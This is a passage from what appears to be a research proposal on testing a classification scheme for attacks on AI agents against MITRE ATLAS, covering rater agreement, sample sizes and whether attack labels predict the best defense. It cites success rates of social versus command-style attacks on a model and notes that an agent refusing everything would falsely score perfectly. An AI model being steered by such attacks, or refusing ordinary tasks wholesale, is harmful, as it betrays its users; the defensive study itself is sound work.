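Linking is the best choice for now because it is the easiest to reverse. If analysts can't use a field consistently, they can drop it without affecting anyone's ATLAS codes. MITRE could later adopt the fields that prove useful.

### A test of the record

All eight fields are based on known attacks, so it is not surprising that those attacks fit. To test the scheme fairly, researchers would finalize it and its instructions, publish them with a date, and then classify only attacks disclosed after that date.

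Analysts from several organizations, none of whom helped design the scheme, should independently label each attack from the same documents. They should also label the attacks with ATLAS, with half of the analysts starting with ATLAS and half with the new scheme. Comparing the two sets of labels would show whether the new scheme improves on what teams already have.

The researchers should report agreement separately for each field, since near-perfect agreement on delivery could hide confusion about construction in a combined score. Cohen's kappa suits fields where the analyst picks one value. For construction, where several labels may apply, each label needs its own kappa. For success rates, the researchers should check whether analysts copied the same rate, number of tries and model version from the report.

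The test needs a fairly large sample. For two analysts and N attacks, the standard error of kappa is roughly

SE = √(p_o(1 − p_o) / N) / (1 − p_e).

If raters classify 100 attacks with 80 percent observed agreement and 50 percent chance agreement, kappa is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.08. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, or from mediocre to good agreement. With 400 attacks, it would narrow to about 0.52 to 0.68.

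Collecting that many real incidents would take years. Damianakis and Psounis analyzed only thirteen named incidents from 2024 to 2026. Researchers would therefore have to add new competition entries and demonstrations, and report those results separately because such attacks may be easier or harder to label than real incidents.

The second half of the test would check whether the labels predict which defense works, since agreement alone isn't enough. Researchers would run each attack many times against several models, first with no defense and then with each defense in turn. Before seeing the results, they would write down a rule for choosing a defense from the labels. The rule couldn't use the control field, since that would give away the answer.

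A simplified example shows how to score it. In SEA, when GPT-5.4 had a safety instruction, 0.6 percent of purely social attacks succeeded, compared with 45.0 percent of those with overt commands. Suppose the two kinds were equally common and a second defense, a filter, let through 20 percent of each.

| Way of choosing the defense | Attacks that still succeed |
|---|---|
| Always the safety instruction | 22.8% |
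| Always the filter | 20.0% |
| Instruction for social attacks, filter for commands | 10.3% |

The construction label would be worth 9.7 percentage points here, compared with the best single defense. A scheme that gave both kinds of attack the same label could do no better than 20 percent. (A real company might use both defenses at once, so the test should include combinations.)

The labels could also turn out to be useless. If a spending limit stopped every attack on a payment agent, the rule would give the same defense for every construction, and recording how the attacker persuaded the agent wouldn't improve it. That would be a good reason to drop the construction field for payment agents, even if analysts agreed on it perfectly.

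The result would be more credible if the researchers let attackers rewrite their messages after seeing the defense, because a label that predicts only that one wording will fail has little value. The researchers should also run ordinary tasks with each defense, since an agent that refuses everything would score perfectly on attacks.

Finally, they should measure how long analysts take to complete the full record and how long they take to complete only the four shared fields. If the full record took an hour and the shared fields took ten minutes, a response team could decide whether the better choice of defense was worth the extra fifty minutes.
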